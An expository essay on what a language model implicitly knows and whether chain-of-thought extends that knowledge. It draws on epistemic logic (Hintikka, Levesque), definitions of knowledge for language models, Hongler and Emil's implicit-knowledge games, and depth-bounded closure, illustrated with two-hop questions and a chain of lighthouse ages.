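# What a language model implicitly knows, and whether chain-of-thought extends it

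## What happens when a language model answers at once, and when it writes steps first?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and afterwards it can answer many factual questions without consulting a document or search engine. The facts it can supply this way are its parametric knowledge. It is hard to say where that knowledge ends. A model may answer one question immediately, get another right only after writing intermediate steps, and fail a third even though it contains everything the answer requires. Implicit knowledge is what a permitted procedure can obtain from a model, even if the model does not give it when asked directly. Definitions differ in which procedures they permit. The best-known procedure is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer and can then read that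 text. Whether this extends what the model knows, or only brings out what it knew already, depends a good deal on how the program works.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. For example, the list for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

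A language model computes with weights, which are numbers set during training. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion of them and the largest has 235 billion. During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Qwen3's training used about 36 trillion tokens. In ordinary use afterwards, the weights stay fixed. If the training text mentioned that somebody was born in Porto, any trace that remains of that sentence is a small difference across many weights, and there is no entry to look up.

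Information can also be in the context, the text available to the model when it produces its next token. The context includes the question, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. Its maximum length is roughly 32,000 tokens for the two smallest Qwen3 models and 128,000 for the others. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that 2026 model.

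Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for tasks such as translation. A transformer turns each token of the context into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest Qwen3 model has 28 layers and the largest has 94. In each layer, a component called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a second component then transforms each vector separately. Each layer passes its output up to the next layer, never back to an earlier one.

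A forward pass is one run of the context through all the layers. From the vector at the last position, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the context and runs the whole sequence through the model again to get the next one, as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes. An answer of forty tokens takes forty passes. With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so "the model's answer" is shorthand for a distribution over answers.

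### One question by two routes

Take an invented question: "In which city was the spouse of A born?" Suppose that A is married to B and that B was born in Porto. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, which gives (A, spouse, B) and (B, birthplace, Porto) here. Each relation acts as a function from one entity to another, and the question asks for

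$$\text{birthplace}(\text{spouse}(A)).$$

Each lookup is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. B, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity.

When the model must answer at once, the context ends with the question and the word "Answer:", and the next token has to be "Porto" (assuming the name is a single token). One forward pass must then do both hops. The lower layers have to produce a vector that represents B, and a higher layer has to get from B to Porto. If the vector represents B only from layer 30 onward, but the weights that link B to Porto are in layer 20, the pass can't return to layer 20 to use them. The second lookup then fails, even though the model could answer each half of the question separately.

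Yao and colleagues traced this process in small models. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about 500 invented people and on questions of two to four hops. In the four-hop model, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from its internal states. Only the last position before the answer consistently carried all the bridge entities. To test whether the model relied on them, they replaced the vector at that position, one layer at a time, with the vector from a question that differed in a single bridge entity. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Swapping the first bridge entity lowered that probability most in layer 1, and swapping the second lowered it most in layers 2 and 3. For later hops, the largest drops came in higher layers.

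So in these models the chain of lookups really does run up the stack. But they are tiny networks that saw little except such questions, and on the larger of the two datasets the four-hop task took 100 times as many training questions as the two-hop one. I would not be surprised

 if a large model trained on ordinary text managed both hops for some relations and not for others.

When the model writes steps first, it can begin with "The spouse of A is", and the next pass needs only the first hop to produce "B". The name is now a token in the context, so every layer of the following pass can use it, starting at layer 1. The model then has only the one-hop question of where B was born left to answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a transformer, written text is the only path by which information from later layers gets back to earlier ones. Attention doesn't provide another path,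 because a layer can read only what the layers below it have computed at earlier positions.

A token carries less information than the vector it was sampled from, though. The vector may have leaned mostly towards B and a little towards B's sister, but sampling keeps only one name. If it picks the sister, the later passes use her name. Writing the steps changes only the model's input, and the weights stay the same.

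Some newer designs depart from this description by feeding a hidden vector back into the network, along with a token or in place of one. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) discuss several in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, including COCONUT and the "full-bandwidth transformer". They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a company's claim about its own models, but if it is right, these models have not gained a long hidden loop.

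### Four cases behind one wrong answer

Suppose the model answers "Lisbon". Quite different conditions could lie behind the mistake:

- The weights do not hold the fact. No training text gave B's birthplace, or one did and left no usable trace. Writing can then produce a guess, which may of course be right. Yao and colleagues excluded this possibility by putting every single fact about every invented person into the training text.
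- The weights hold the fact, but the model does not produce it when asked. Even "In which city was B born?" gets a wrong answer, although other evidence, such as a correct reply to a different wording, points to storage. There is nothing to derive here. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, report that models recalled some facts of this simple kind with thinking switched on and almost never with it off.
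- The weights do not hold the fact, but it follows from facts that they do hold. One training document mentioned A's marriage and another B's birth, and none put the two together. The test questions in the experiment with invented people were of this sort.
- The fact is available only while it stands in the context. The user pastes in B's obituary and the model answers correctly. In a new conversation without the obituary the answer is gone, since reading it changed no weights.

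More than one of these cases can apply to the same question. The model may fail the two-hop question because it does not recall who A's spouse is, in which case the question does not test its ability to join facts. A correct answer is also ambiguous. If a web page stated outright that A's spouse comes from Porto, the model may have stored that as one fact and answered without joining two.

Once the model has written "B was born in Porto", that sentence is in the context, as the obituary was, and later passes can use both. The obituary brought in outside information, while the model's sentence came from its weights, the question and random sampling. Someone who sees only that sentence cannot tell whether the model recalled it, derived it or made it up.

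### From scratchpads to a thinking mode

Letting models write steps before answering grew out of their trouble with arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this trouble to the single forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers and so cannot do more computation for a harder problem. They trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones. Nye and colleagues also saw an advantage in how little information a token carries, since rounding each intermediate state to a definite symbol should keep small errors from building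 up.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They put eight worked problems into the prompt, each with its reasoning ahead of the answer: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so 5 + 6 = 11. Given a new problem, the model imitated the pattern. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion weights; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Two control experiments bear on why it worked. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning. The same happened when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, which fits the mechanics, because no pass can read text that does not exist yet. (The result with the dots comes from arithmetic problems and the models of 2022. Gekhman and Herzig found that meaningless filler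 does help newer models to recall facts.)

A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead. Their procedure makes the mechanism easy to see because it runs the model twice. The first run produces the reasoning. The second run receives the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and produces the answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy with one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

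Developers have since trained models to write steps before answering, under names such as "thinking" or "reasoning mode". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes training the larger Qwen3 models on long written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The same weights can then run with thinking on or off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in thinking mode the model writes its reasoning inside a marked block, and that to turn thinking off, the software fills in an empty block and the model then answers directly.

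Such switches are common but far from universal. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that take images as well as text, 13 of the 21 open models have an official thinking mode. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation of the feature, users can turn thinking off on Claude Sonnet 5 and, except at the highest effort settings, on Claude Haiku 5.5, but not on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI offers a reasoning effort of "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra, while the lowest setting on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is "low". Even the lowest setting may leave some reasoning on, as "minimal" does on Gemini 3 Flash, according to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026).

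Comparing answers with and without written steps, on the same weights, is the cleanest experiment available on what writing does. Outsiders cannot run it on several of the strongest models. They also cannot read the steps a Claude model wrote before its answer, since Anthropic returns a summary at most. Where users can turn thinking off, the way they do it can affect the results. In *S1Arena-MM*, some models did 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points worse on images and video with thinking on and an empty thought than with thinking off, although they wrote no steps in either condition.

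The remaining questions are which of the four cases count as knowledge and which of them change when the model writes steps first. Under a strict definition, the model knows only what it answers when asked, so it doesn't know the birthplace of A's spouse until it can name it. A generous definition would include everything that follows from what the weights hold, which may be far more than anyone had in mind. Writing steps cannot add a missing fact to the weights, but it might help the model produce a fact it has stored or combine two facts it has never seen together.

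## Does a model know everything that follows from what it knows?

Under the generous definition, a knower knows whatever follows from what it knows. This definition comes from epistemic logic, the branch of philosophical logic that treats knowledge and belief with formal rules, and above all from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Logicians developed it to describe people, and its difficulties showed up early.

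### Hintikka's operator and the closure rule

In Hintikka's logic, $K_a p$ means "agent $a$ knows that $p$". He explained $K$ through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but not see it. A hen in the yard would always cluck, and a dog would never bark. There are four possible worlds, since the yard may or may not contain a hen and may or may not contain a dog. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so she knows there is one. Only one contains a dog, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog. In general, $K_a p$ is true in a world $w$ if and only if $p$ is true in every world that $a$ cannot tell apart from $w$.

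Closure comes with this definition whether one wants it or not. Suppose $p$ is true in every world Zoe has left, and so is "if $p$, then $q$". Then $q$ is true in each of those worlds too, and by the definition she knows $q$. Logicians write this as axiom K:

$$K_a(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (K_a p \rightarrow K_a q).$$

The axiom on its own is fairly mild, because Zoe has to know the implication as well as $p$. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* states the principle with that condition. For example, if I know that grass is green, and know that this entails "grass is green or the sky is blue", then I also know the second statement. Some philosophers reject even this principle.

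The possible-worlds account also implies that Zoe knows every truth of logic, because such a truth holds in every world, including all the worlds she hasn't ruled out. These truths include every implication that holds by logic alone. By axiom K, she therefore knows every logical consequence of what she knows, however long the proof would be. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. It does no harm in simple examples about hens, but if Zoe also knows a set of axioms for arithmetic, the account implies that she knows every theorem that follows from them, including ones that no mathematician has proved.

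Hintikka saw this problem, and wrote that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He kept the rules but changed what they describe. He suggested that if $q$ follows from what someone knows, then $q$ is "defensible" for that person and denying it is "indefensible", even if the person has no idea that $q$ is true. Critics disliked the word "indefensible" because it puts the blame on a proposition when the shortfall is in someone's reasoning capacity. In 1978 Hintikka instead allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has not noticed. An agent who has not ruled out such a world, with $p$ true in it and $q$ false, does not know $q$. But if worlds can break any law of logic, no principle about knowledge holds, and logicians have to add conditions to restore some of these principles.

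### Levesque's two kinds of belief

Computer scientists faced the same problem with programs that store facts as sentences and answer queries about them. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, argued that the concept of belief in Hintikka's tradition was wrong for such systems, and proposed one that was also easier to compute with. The University of Oxford's web page *Levesque - belief and awareness* roughly describes the idea: an agent has a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes all the logical consequences of the explicit beliefs. The logic has a separate operator for each kind. Implicit belief is still fully closed under logical consequence, while explicit belief uses a weaker version of the possible-worlds definition.

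In the invented question about the birthplace of A's spouse, the explicit beliefs would be that A is married to B and that B was born in Porto. The implicit beliefs would include that A's spouse was born in Porto and every other consequence of the explicit beliefs, even those that neither the agent nor anyone else could ever work out.

Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs. It also proposed a second logic, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In later versions of this approach, explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. This explains why someone who has never heard of prime numbers has no views on them. It explains less well why a chess player who has every relevant concept, and can ask whether White wins with perfect play, still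 doesn't know. To cover that case, "awareness" would have to include having worked out the answer.

### Five definitions applied to language models

All of this assumes that the agent starts with a definite set of beliefs. Nobody can read such a set off a language model's weights, so anyone who wants to apply closure to a model must first say which propositions it believes.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) did this for five definitions from philosophy. They say a model believes $p$ if it assigns $p$ high confidence compared with the alternatives. For example, if $p$ is that Berlin is the capital of Germany, one alternative is that Hamburg is. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, to rate each definition on a five-point scale. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means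 a rating of 1 or 2.

| Definition | The model knows $p$ if | Closure | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | $p$ is true, and the model believes $p$ and everything $p$ implies, and believes nothing that implies not-$p$ | Full | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| j-knowledge (justification) | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and there is some rationale for it | Not mentioned | 47% agreed, 33.9% disagreed | 57% agreed |
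| g-knowledge (knowledge as a basic notion) | $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Not mentioned | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| v-knowledge (intellectual virtue) | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief aims only at truth | Not mentioned | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| p-knowledge (prediction) | the model probably tb-knows $p$ and the relevant consequences of $p$ | Probable, for relevant propositions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

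Fierro and colleagues left closure out of their questionnaire for brevity, so the survey provides little evidence about it. Respondents who rated tb-knowledge were judging only the idea of true belief. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in their wording of p-knowledge put some people off. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of the philosophers answered yes and 54% no, compared with 34% yes and 31% no among the computer scientists.

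Tb-knowledge requires closure for every consequence, while p-knowledge requires it only for relevant consequences and only with high probability. Model editing shows what "relevant" could mean. If a researcher edits a model's weights so that it places Lionel Messi at a different football club, its answers about his league and country of residence should change too, but nobody would check its answers about prime numbers. The other three definitions don't mention closure, but a formal appendix builds on a standard epistemic logic that includes axiom K. Taken strictly, the appendix brings back much of closure for definitions that seemed to avoid it.

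In Hintikka's logic, closure makes a knower logically omniscient, because if Zoe knows $p$, she also knows every $q$ that follows from it, however remote. Tb-knowledge instead makes closure a condition for knowing $p$, so a model that doesn't believe one of these consequences doesn't tb-know $p$. Every truth of logic follows from any proposition, so a model that lacks confidence in a single obscure logical truth would tb-know nothing, not even that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

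In practice, a tester can only sample a few consequences. Fierro and colleagues demonstrate this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, which follows from their being mammals. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore fails the test for tb-knowledge. It passes the test for p-knowledge because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases and leads to few wrong predictions.

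For j-knowledge, the tester asks for a step-by-step explanation and checks whether the steps are correct. Llama-3 passed by listing the features of mammals, matching them to the platypus and noting that it lays eggs, unlike "most other mammals". For v-knowledge, a tester would have to trace the answer to training text and show that the model treats that text as reliable. Nobody yet knows how to do this well. Fierro and colleagues advise against using g-knowledge because, on its simplest reading, a model knows whatever it outputs.

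The platypus result is a single example, and the model's short answers contradict each other only if "mammals do not lay eggs" is read as a claim about every mammal. Most people would also answer no to "Do mammals lay eggs?" and would add the exception if pressed. Llama-3 added it when it wrote more. The contradiction may reflect loose phrasing more than confusion about platypuses.

### Whatever an algorithm could extract

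Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, avoid the question of which sentences a model believes. They start from the probabilities it assigns to text. For a string of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, a model $M$ gives

$$P_M(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P_M(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}),$$

the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They call this the model's measure. Everything the model does as a text generator depends on it.

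A model's explicit knowledge, in their terms, is the set of questions it answers correctly with reasonably high probability when sampled. For example, if a model is asked how many legs an ant has, the wording will vary between samples, but most answers will contain a 6, so the model explicitly knows that ants have six legs. Implicit knowledge is the set of answers that some algorithm could compute from the measure. Sampling an answer is one such algorithm, so all explicit knowledge is also implicit.

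The converse fails even for simple questions. Suppose a prompt starts by repeating "Elephant" five times, then asks what the model would say if it had to name five random animals and could disregard everything before. According to Hongler and Emil, the answers depend on which animals the prompt starts with, although they shouldn't. The model cannot simulate how it would answer without those opening words. An outside program can easily get the answer by running the model on the request alone.

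Most of their other examples rely on the difference between recognising a solution and finding one. A 3-colouring of a graph gives each of its points one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A model can check a proposed colouring by going through the lines one at a time. If it does this reliably, an algorithm can generate every possible colouring, give each one to the model, read off the probability of the answer "valid", and stop at the first that the model accepts. That colouring is therefore part of the model's implicit knowledge. But a graph of 100 points has $3^{100}$ possible colourings, about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Hongler and Emil point out that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient method works for all large graphs, so the model will not just write down a colouring when asked.

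Similarly, a model may be able to tell whether a chess move is legal and still play badly. An algorithm could ask the model which moves are legal in the opening position, then which replies are legal, and continue until it had the whole tree of possible games. It would then work backwards from the finished games, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. This gives perfect play, so Hongler and Emil count it as part of the model's implicit knowledge.

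A better model might close the gap in both examples, but Hongler and Emil describe a game for which they argue no model can. The first player names a string $s$ of 1,000 tokens. The second player then names a string $t$ of 50 tokens, and the first player scores $-\log P_M(s \mid t)$, the model's surprisal for $s$ after $t$. The second player loses the same amount. There are finitely many strings, so a best $s$ exists and an algorithm could find it in principle. Suppose that the model, given the rules of the game, reliably outputs this best $s$. The rules take fewer than 50 tokens, so the second player can name them as $t$, which makes $s$ likely and the score low. If the model outputs $s$ half the time, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. But with a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's, a counting argument shows that some strings score above 11,000 against every possible $t$. The best string is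 therefore in the model's implicit knowledge but can't be in its explicit knowledge. The argument is related to the old paradox about the shortest sentence that cannot be described in ten words.

Hongler and Emil remark that an answer reached by chain-of-thought can count as either explicit or implicit knowledge. It can count as explicit because the model eventually samples it, conditional on the reasoning it has written, or as implicit because a particular algorithm, "sample some reasoning, append it, then sample an answer", extracted it from the measure. They add that reasoning models resemble the colouring search, because the model explores several possibilities and singles out one that it recognises as promising but might not have produced at the start. Suppose a model can name the birthplace of A's spouse only after writing "The spouse of A is B". Whether the birthplace is explicit knowledge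 depends on whether "asking the model" includes letting it write.

### What unbounded definitions give away

Levesque's implicit belief and Hongler and Emil's implicit knowledge both allow derivations of any length. Under either definition, a model that knows the rules of chess implicitly knows how to play perfectly, and a model that knows a set of axioms implicitly knows all their theorems. The algorithm for theorems is even simpler than the one for chess. It goes through all possible texts in order of length and asks the model whether each is a valid proof of the statement, so it eventually finds a proof if one exists.

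In the discussion around Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a post about whether artificial general intelligence is likely within ten years, one participant relayed a version of this idea for language models. On this view, models memorise what people already know and use chain-of-thought to combine it repeatedly, so they could approach the "deductive closure of human knowledge". Another participant objected that this was far too powerful. The axioms of set theory are a small part of human knowledge, and their closure alone contains every mathematical statement provable from them, including the answers to most open conjectures. (Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms, so the closure doesn't settle them.) The first participant agreed that the idea needed computational bounds.

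The phrase has a second weakness if "human knowledge" means what people have written down, because people contradict one another, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Llama-3's short answers provide an example. Platypuses lay eggs, so either platypuses lay eggs or Lisbon is the capital of France. But platypuses are mammals, and mammals do not lay eggs, so platypuses do not lay eggs. It follows that Lisbon is the capital of France. The same steps would prove any other sentence. In terms of possible worlds, inconsistent beliefs fit no world, so they fit no world in which the sentence about Lisbon is false.

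Strictly, this is a problem only for belief, because knowledge has to be true and truths do not contradict each other. But before we can close only a model's true beliefs under deduction, somebody has to sort them from the false ones, and a training corpus of trillions of tokens surely contains both true and false statements.

Hongler and Emil's searches rely on a model's judgements, which are never perfect. If a model wrongly accepts one illegal move in a million, a search through the whole tree of chess will include an enormous number of illegal games, and the result is perfect play of a slightly different game. The problem is worse in the search for proofs, which stops at the first text the model accepts. Among billions of short, meaningless texts, there may well be one that the model wrongly accepts as a proof, and the search would find it long before reaching a real one.

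### What the information fixes

The best reply to these objections is that they misread the definition. On this reply, implicit knowledge is what a body of information settles, regardless of what the agent can do with that information. For example, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, even though no one knows the answer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case for awareness logic, agents do not have to compute their implicit knowledge or answer questions from it, so omniscience is a problem only for explicit knowledge. Hintikka's original logic can also be read as an account of what is implicit in somebody's knowledge.

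This is a coherent position, and it has a use. It separates the wrong answers that reasoning could in principle put right, because the correct one follows from what the weights hold, from those that it could not. The closure marks the outer limit of what derivation can achieve. (It marks a limit only if the stored facts are consistent, or if one adopts a weaker logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Otherwise every city in the world is a consequence.)

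If a model implicitly knows everything that follows from its stored facts, then saying that it implicitly knows $q$ predicts nothing about its behaviour. A leaflet containing the rules of chess determines perfect play as fully as a language model does, but nobody would say the leaflet knows how to play. Two models that have stored the same facts have the same implicit knowledge, even if one easily answers two-hop questions and the other never does. This is a serious drawback for studying what chain-of-thought changes. Deriving a consequence of the stored facts cannot enlarge a set that already contains all their consequences, so this definition rules out any change in implicit knowledge before an experiment is run.

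Hongler and Emil don't rely on this reply. They admit that the space of implicit questions is "absurdly large" and that some of these questions are worthless, such as inverting a cryptographic function, where a nearly correct answer is no better than a wrong one. They are interested in the part of the gap where partial success is possible, which they turn into games for testing models.

### A budget for the computation

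In March 2026 the same group added a computation limit to its definitions. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines explicit knowledge as the questions and tasks for which a model generates a correct solution with sufficiently high probability, "given a fixed computation budget". It defines implicit knowledge as what an algorithm with access to the model's probabilities can answer, also within a fixed budget.

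Implicit and explicit knowledge still differ. Take a sentence of 40 tokens, each with a probability of one quarter given those before it. A program with direct access to the model can read the 40 probabilities and multiply them. Someone who can only sample from the model needs about $4^{40}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{24}$, to get the sentence. So the sentence's probability is implicit knowledge given a modest amount of computation, but no realistic amount would make it explicit. As Hongler and colleagues note, explicit knowledge also changes with the sampling method and with fine-tuning, since a model trained to refuse certain questions may stop answering some that its earlier version could answer. Implicit knowledge, as they define it, doesn't depend on the sampling method, and it exists even for a raw model that has never learned to answer questions.

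Most of the extravagant cases are ruled out. A graph of 10 points has 59,049 possible colourings, and a program can ask a model about each one. A graph of 100 points has too many colourings for this method. Perfect play in chess is also infeasible, and the chess game that Hongler and colleagues now describe is much more modest. A second model checks that each move is legal. After a fixed number of moves, a program compares the probabilities that this second model assigns to "white is winning" and "black is winning". The players might learn to exploit the second model's errors, and Hongler and colleagues expect to drop games in which that is too easy.

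A written chain of thought is part of the text the model generates, so an answer at the end of it seems to count as explicit knowledge whenever the whole text fits the budget. The same answer can then be explicit knowledge with a budget of 10,000 tokens but not with a budget of 10. Hongler and colleagues don't specify a budget, and any choice would make knowledge depend partly on how many tokens the model is allowed to generate. With a larger budget, a model implicitly knows more even though its weights haven't changed.

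Even with a compute budget, the definition allows an algorithm to ignore the model's probabilities. A one-line program that prints "Porto" answers the question about A's spouse with almost no computation, and would do so even if the model's weights were random. Hongler and Emil call their definition informal and clearly intend something narrower, "all that can be inferred from the current knowledge". To capture that, the definition has to restrict what information is built into the algorithm as well as how long it may run, for instance by fixing a single algorithm for a whole class of questions before anyone has looked up the answers.

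## How does a limit on reasoning steps change the definition?

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, challenged his colleagues to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. People barely understand what advanced neural networks compute, and he thought it was better to start with one hard, concrete case than with a general theory of understanding. Much of the discussion under his post was about the word "know". Someone asked whether a person who met the challenge could play the program on even terms. One reply said they probably could, though the program can do more computation than a person. This led to the objection that a program allowed more computation doesn't have to know anything beforehand. The best Go program might be a short instruction to train a network for a million years, using the method of AlphaZero (a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself), and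 then play with the result.

The participants disagreed about what such a program knows. One answer was that it knows whatever the trained network will know. Another was that a human player knows more about Go than the program does at the start, but less than it will know after it has done its computing. A third was that knowing something means having a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which one can extract the thing fairly easily. The first answer implies that a few lines of code already know as much about Go as the strongest network they could ever produce, which is the same problem that unbounded closure has. The second answer depends on how much computation the program has already done, and the third on how much the extraction would take. A usable definition has to limit that computation.

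### Eight links and thirty-six facts

The simplest limit counts steps. Let $K(0)$ be the set of facts a model has stored. (This $K$ is a set of facts, unlike Hintikka's operator.) A step applies some permitted rule to facts already in the set, and $K(d+1)$ adds everything that one step yields from $K(d)$:

$$K(d+1) = K(d) \cup \{\,q : \text{one permitted step yields } q \text{ from facts in } K(d)\,\}.$$

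The number $d$ is the depth bound. The sets never shrink as $d$ grows, and their union is the full closure under the chosen rule.

Suppose a model has stored eight facts about the ages of nine lighthouses: lighthouse 1 is older than lighthouse 2, lighthouse 2 is older than lighthouse 3, and so on up to lighthouse 9. These facts determine which lighthouse is older in every pair. There are $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairs, so the closure contains 36 facts about age. The model has stored 8 of them and would have to derive the other 28.

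To count how many of them are in $K(3)$, suppose first that each step can extend a fact by only one stored link. One step combines "1 is older than 2" with the stored link between 2 and 3 to give "1 is older than 3", and a second step gives "1 is older than 4". After $d$ steps the model has every fact that spans at most $d+1$ links. $K(3)$ therefore contains the 8 facts that span one link, the 7 that span two, the 6 that span three and the 5 that span four, which makes 26.

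Now suppose a step may join any two facts the model has already reached. After one step, it has all the facts that span two links. The second step can join two of those to give facts that span four links, and the third gives facts that span eight, so $K(3)$ contains all 36.

| Depth | Facts reached if each step adds one stored link | Facts reached if a step joins any two facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
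| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 21 | 26 |
| 3 | 26 | 36 |
| 4 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | 33 | 36 |
| 6 | 35 | 36 |
| 7 | 36 | 36 |

The gap widens quickly with longer chains. For a chain of 1,000 links, the first rule needs depth 999 to reach everything, while the second needs depth 10. So "the model knows whatever it can derive in three steps" has no definite meaning until we define a step.

The second rule also saves less work than it appears to. Getting from eight separate links to "1 is older than 9" takes seven joins under either rule. The second rule fits them into three steps by doing four joins at once, then two, then one. A reasoner that can do only one join at a time needs seven steps under either rule. After three steps it has 11 facts, but which 11 depends on the order in which it worked, so $K(3)$ is no longer a single set.

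The question about the birthplace of A's spouse is simpler. It joins two stored facts, so the answer is in $K(1)$ under both rules.

### Depth as nested assumptions

Logicians have built similar bounded definitions that specify more carefully what a step is. In *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013) started from an old puzzle about propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". On the traditional view, a valid conclusion adds no information to its premises, yet no one has a fast general method for checking whether a conclusion follows. They wanted a series of weaker logics approaching full propositional logic, each with a fast method, so that some logic in the series could model the inferences of an agent with limited resources.

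Depth 0, the lowest level, includes only what follows directly from the information an agent already has. If the agent has the information that "$p$ or $q$" is true and $p$ is false, the truth table for "or" requires $q$ to be true, so the agent may add $q$ to its information. The agent may take any number of such steps at depth 0.

Some easy conclusions are out of reach at depth 0, though. Suppose an agent has the information that the keeper is in the tower or the boathouse, that if she is in the tower she is on the island, and that if she is in the boathouse she is on the island. She is obviously on the island. But the agent doesn't have the information that she is in the tower, or that she isn't, so it can't conclude anything further from the three premises without making a temporary assumption. If it assumes she is in the tower, it can conclude that she is on the island. If it assumes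 she isn't, it can conclude that she is in the boathouse, and therefore on the island. D'Agostino and colleagues call the assumed information "virtual", because the agent uses it without having it.

Depth counts how many of these assumptions sit inside one another. A conclusion $A$ follows from premises $\Gamma$ at depth $k$ if there is a permitted statement $B$ such that

$$\Gamma \cup \{B\} \vdash_{k-1} A \quad\text{and}\quad \Gamma \cup \{\neg B\} \vdash_{k-1} A.$$

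The conclusion about the keeper has depth 1. With enough depth the agent can reach every valid conclusion, because it can assume a truth value for each simple statement in turn and so work through the whole truth table. If the agent may assume only statements that already occur as parts of the problem, checking a conclusion at depth 0 takes time at most proportional to $n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the problem. Each extra level of depth multiplies this bound by $n$, so the bound at depth $k$ is proportional to $n^{k+2}$.

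This way of counting treats chains very differently from the table. The eight links can be written as implications, from "if $p_1$ then $p_2$" to "if $p_8$ then $p_9$". An agent that also has $p_1$ gets $p_9$ at depth 0 because it never has to assume anything, and the same would be true for a chain of 1,000 links. Without $p_1$, 36 implications again follow from the chain, and the agent gets only the eight stored ones at depth 0 but all 36 at depth 1. To get "if $p_1$ then $p_9$", it assumes $p_1$ and follows the chain to $p_9$, then assumes that $p_1$ is false, which makes the implication true automatically. The full set therefore takes depth 7, depth 3 or depth 1, depending on whether one counts added links, joins or nested assumptions.

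A depth limit restricts reasoning only if the permitted assumptions are also limited. D'Agostino and colleagues prove that if the agent may assume any statement, even one unrelated to the problem, depth 1 already yields all of classical propositional logic. Each axiom of a standard proof system needs only one level of assumption, and inferring $q$ from $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" adds no depth, so even a million-line proof has depth 1.

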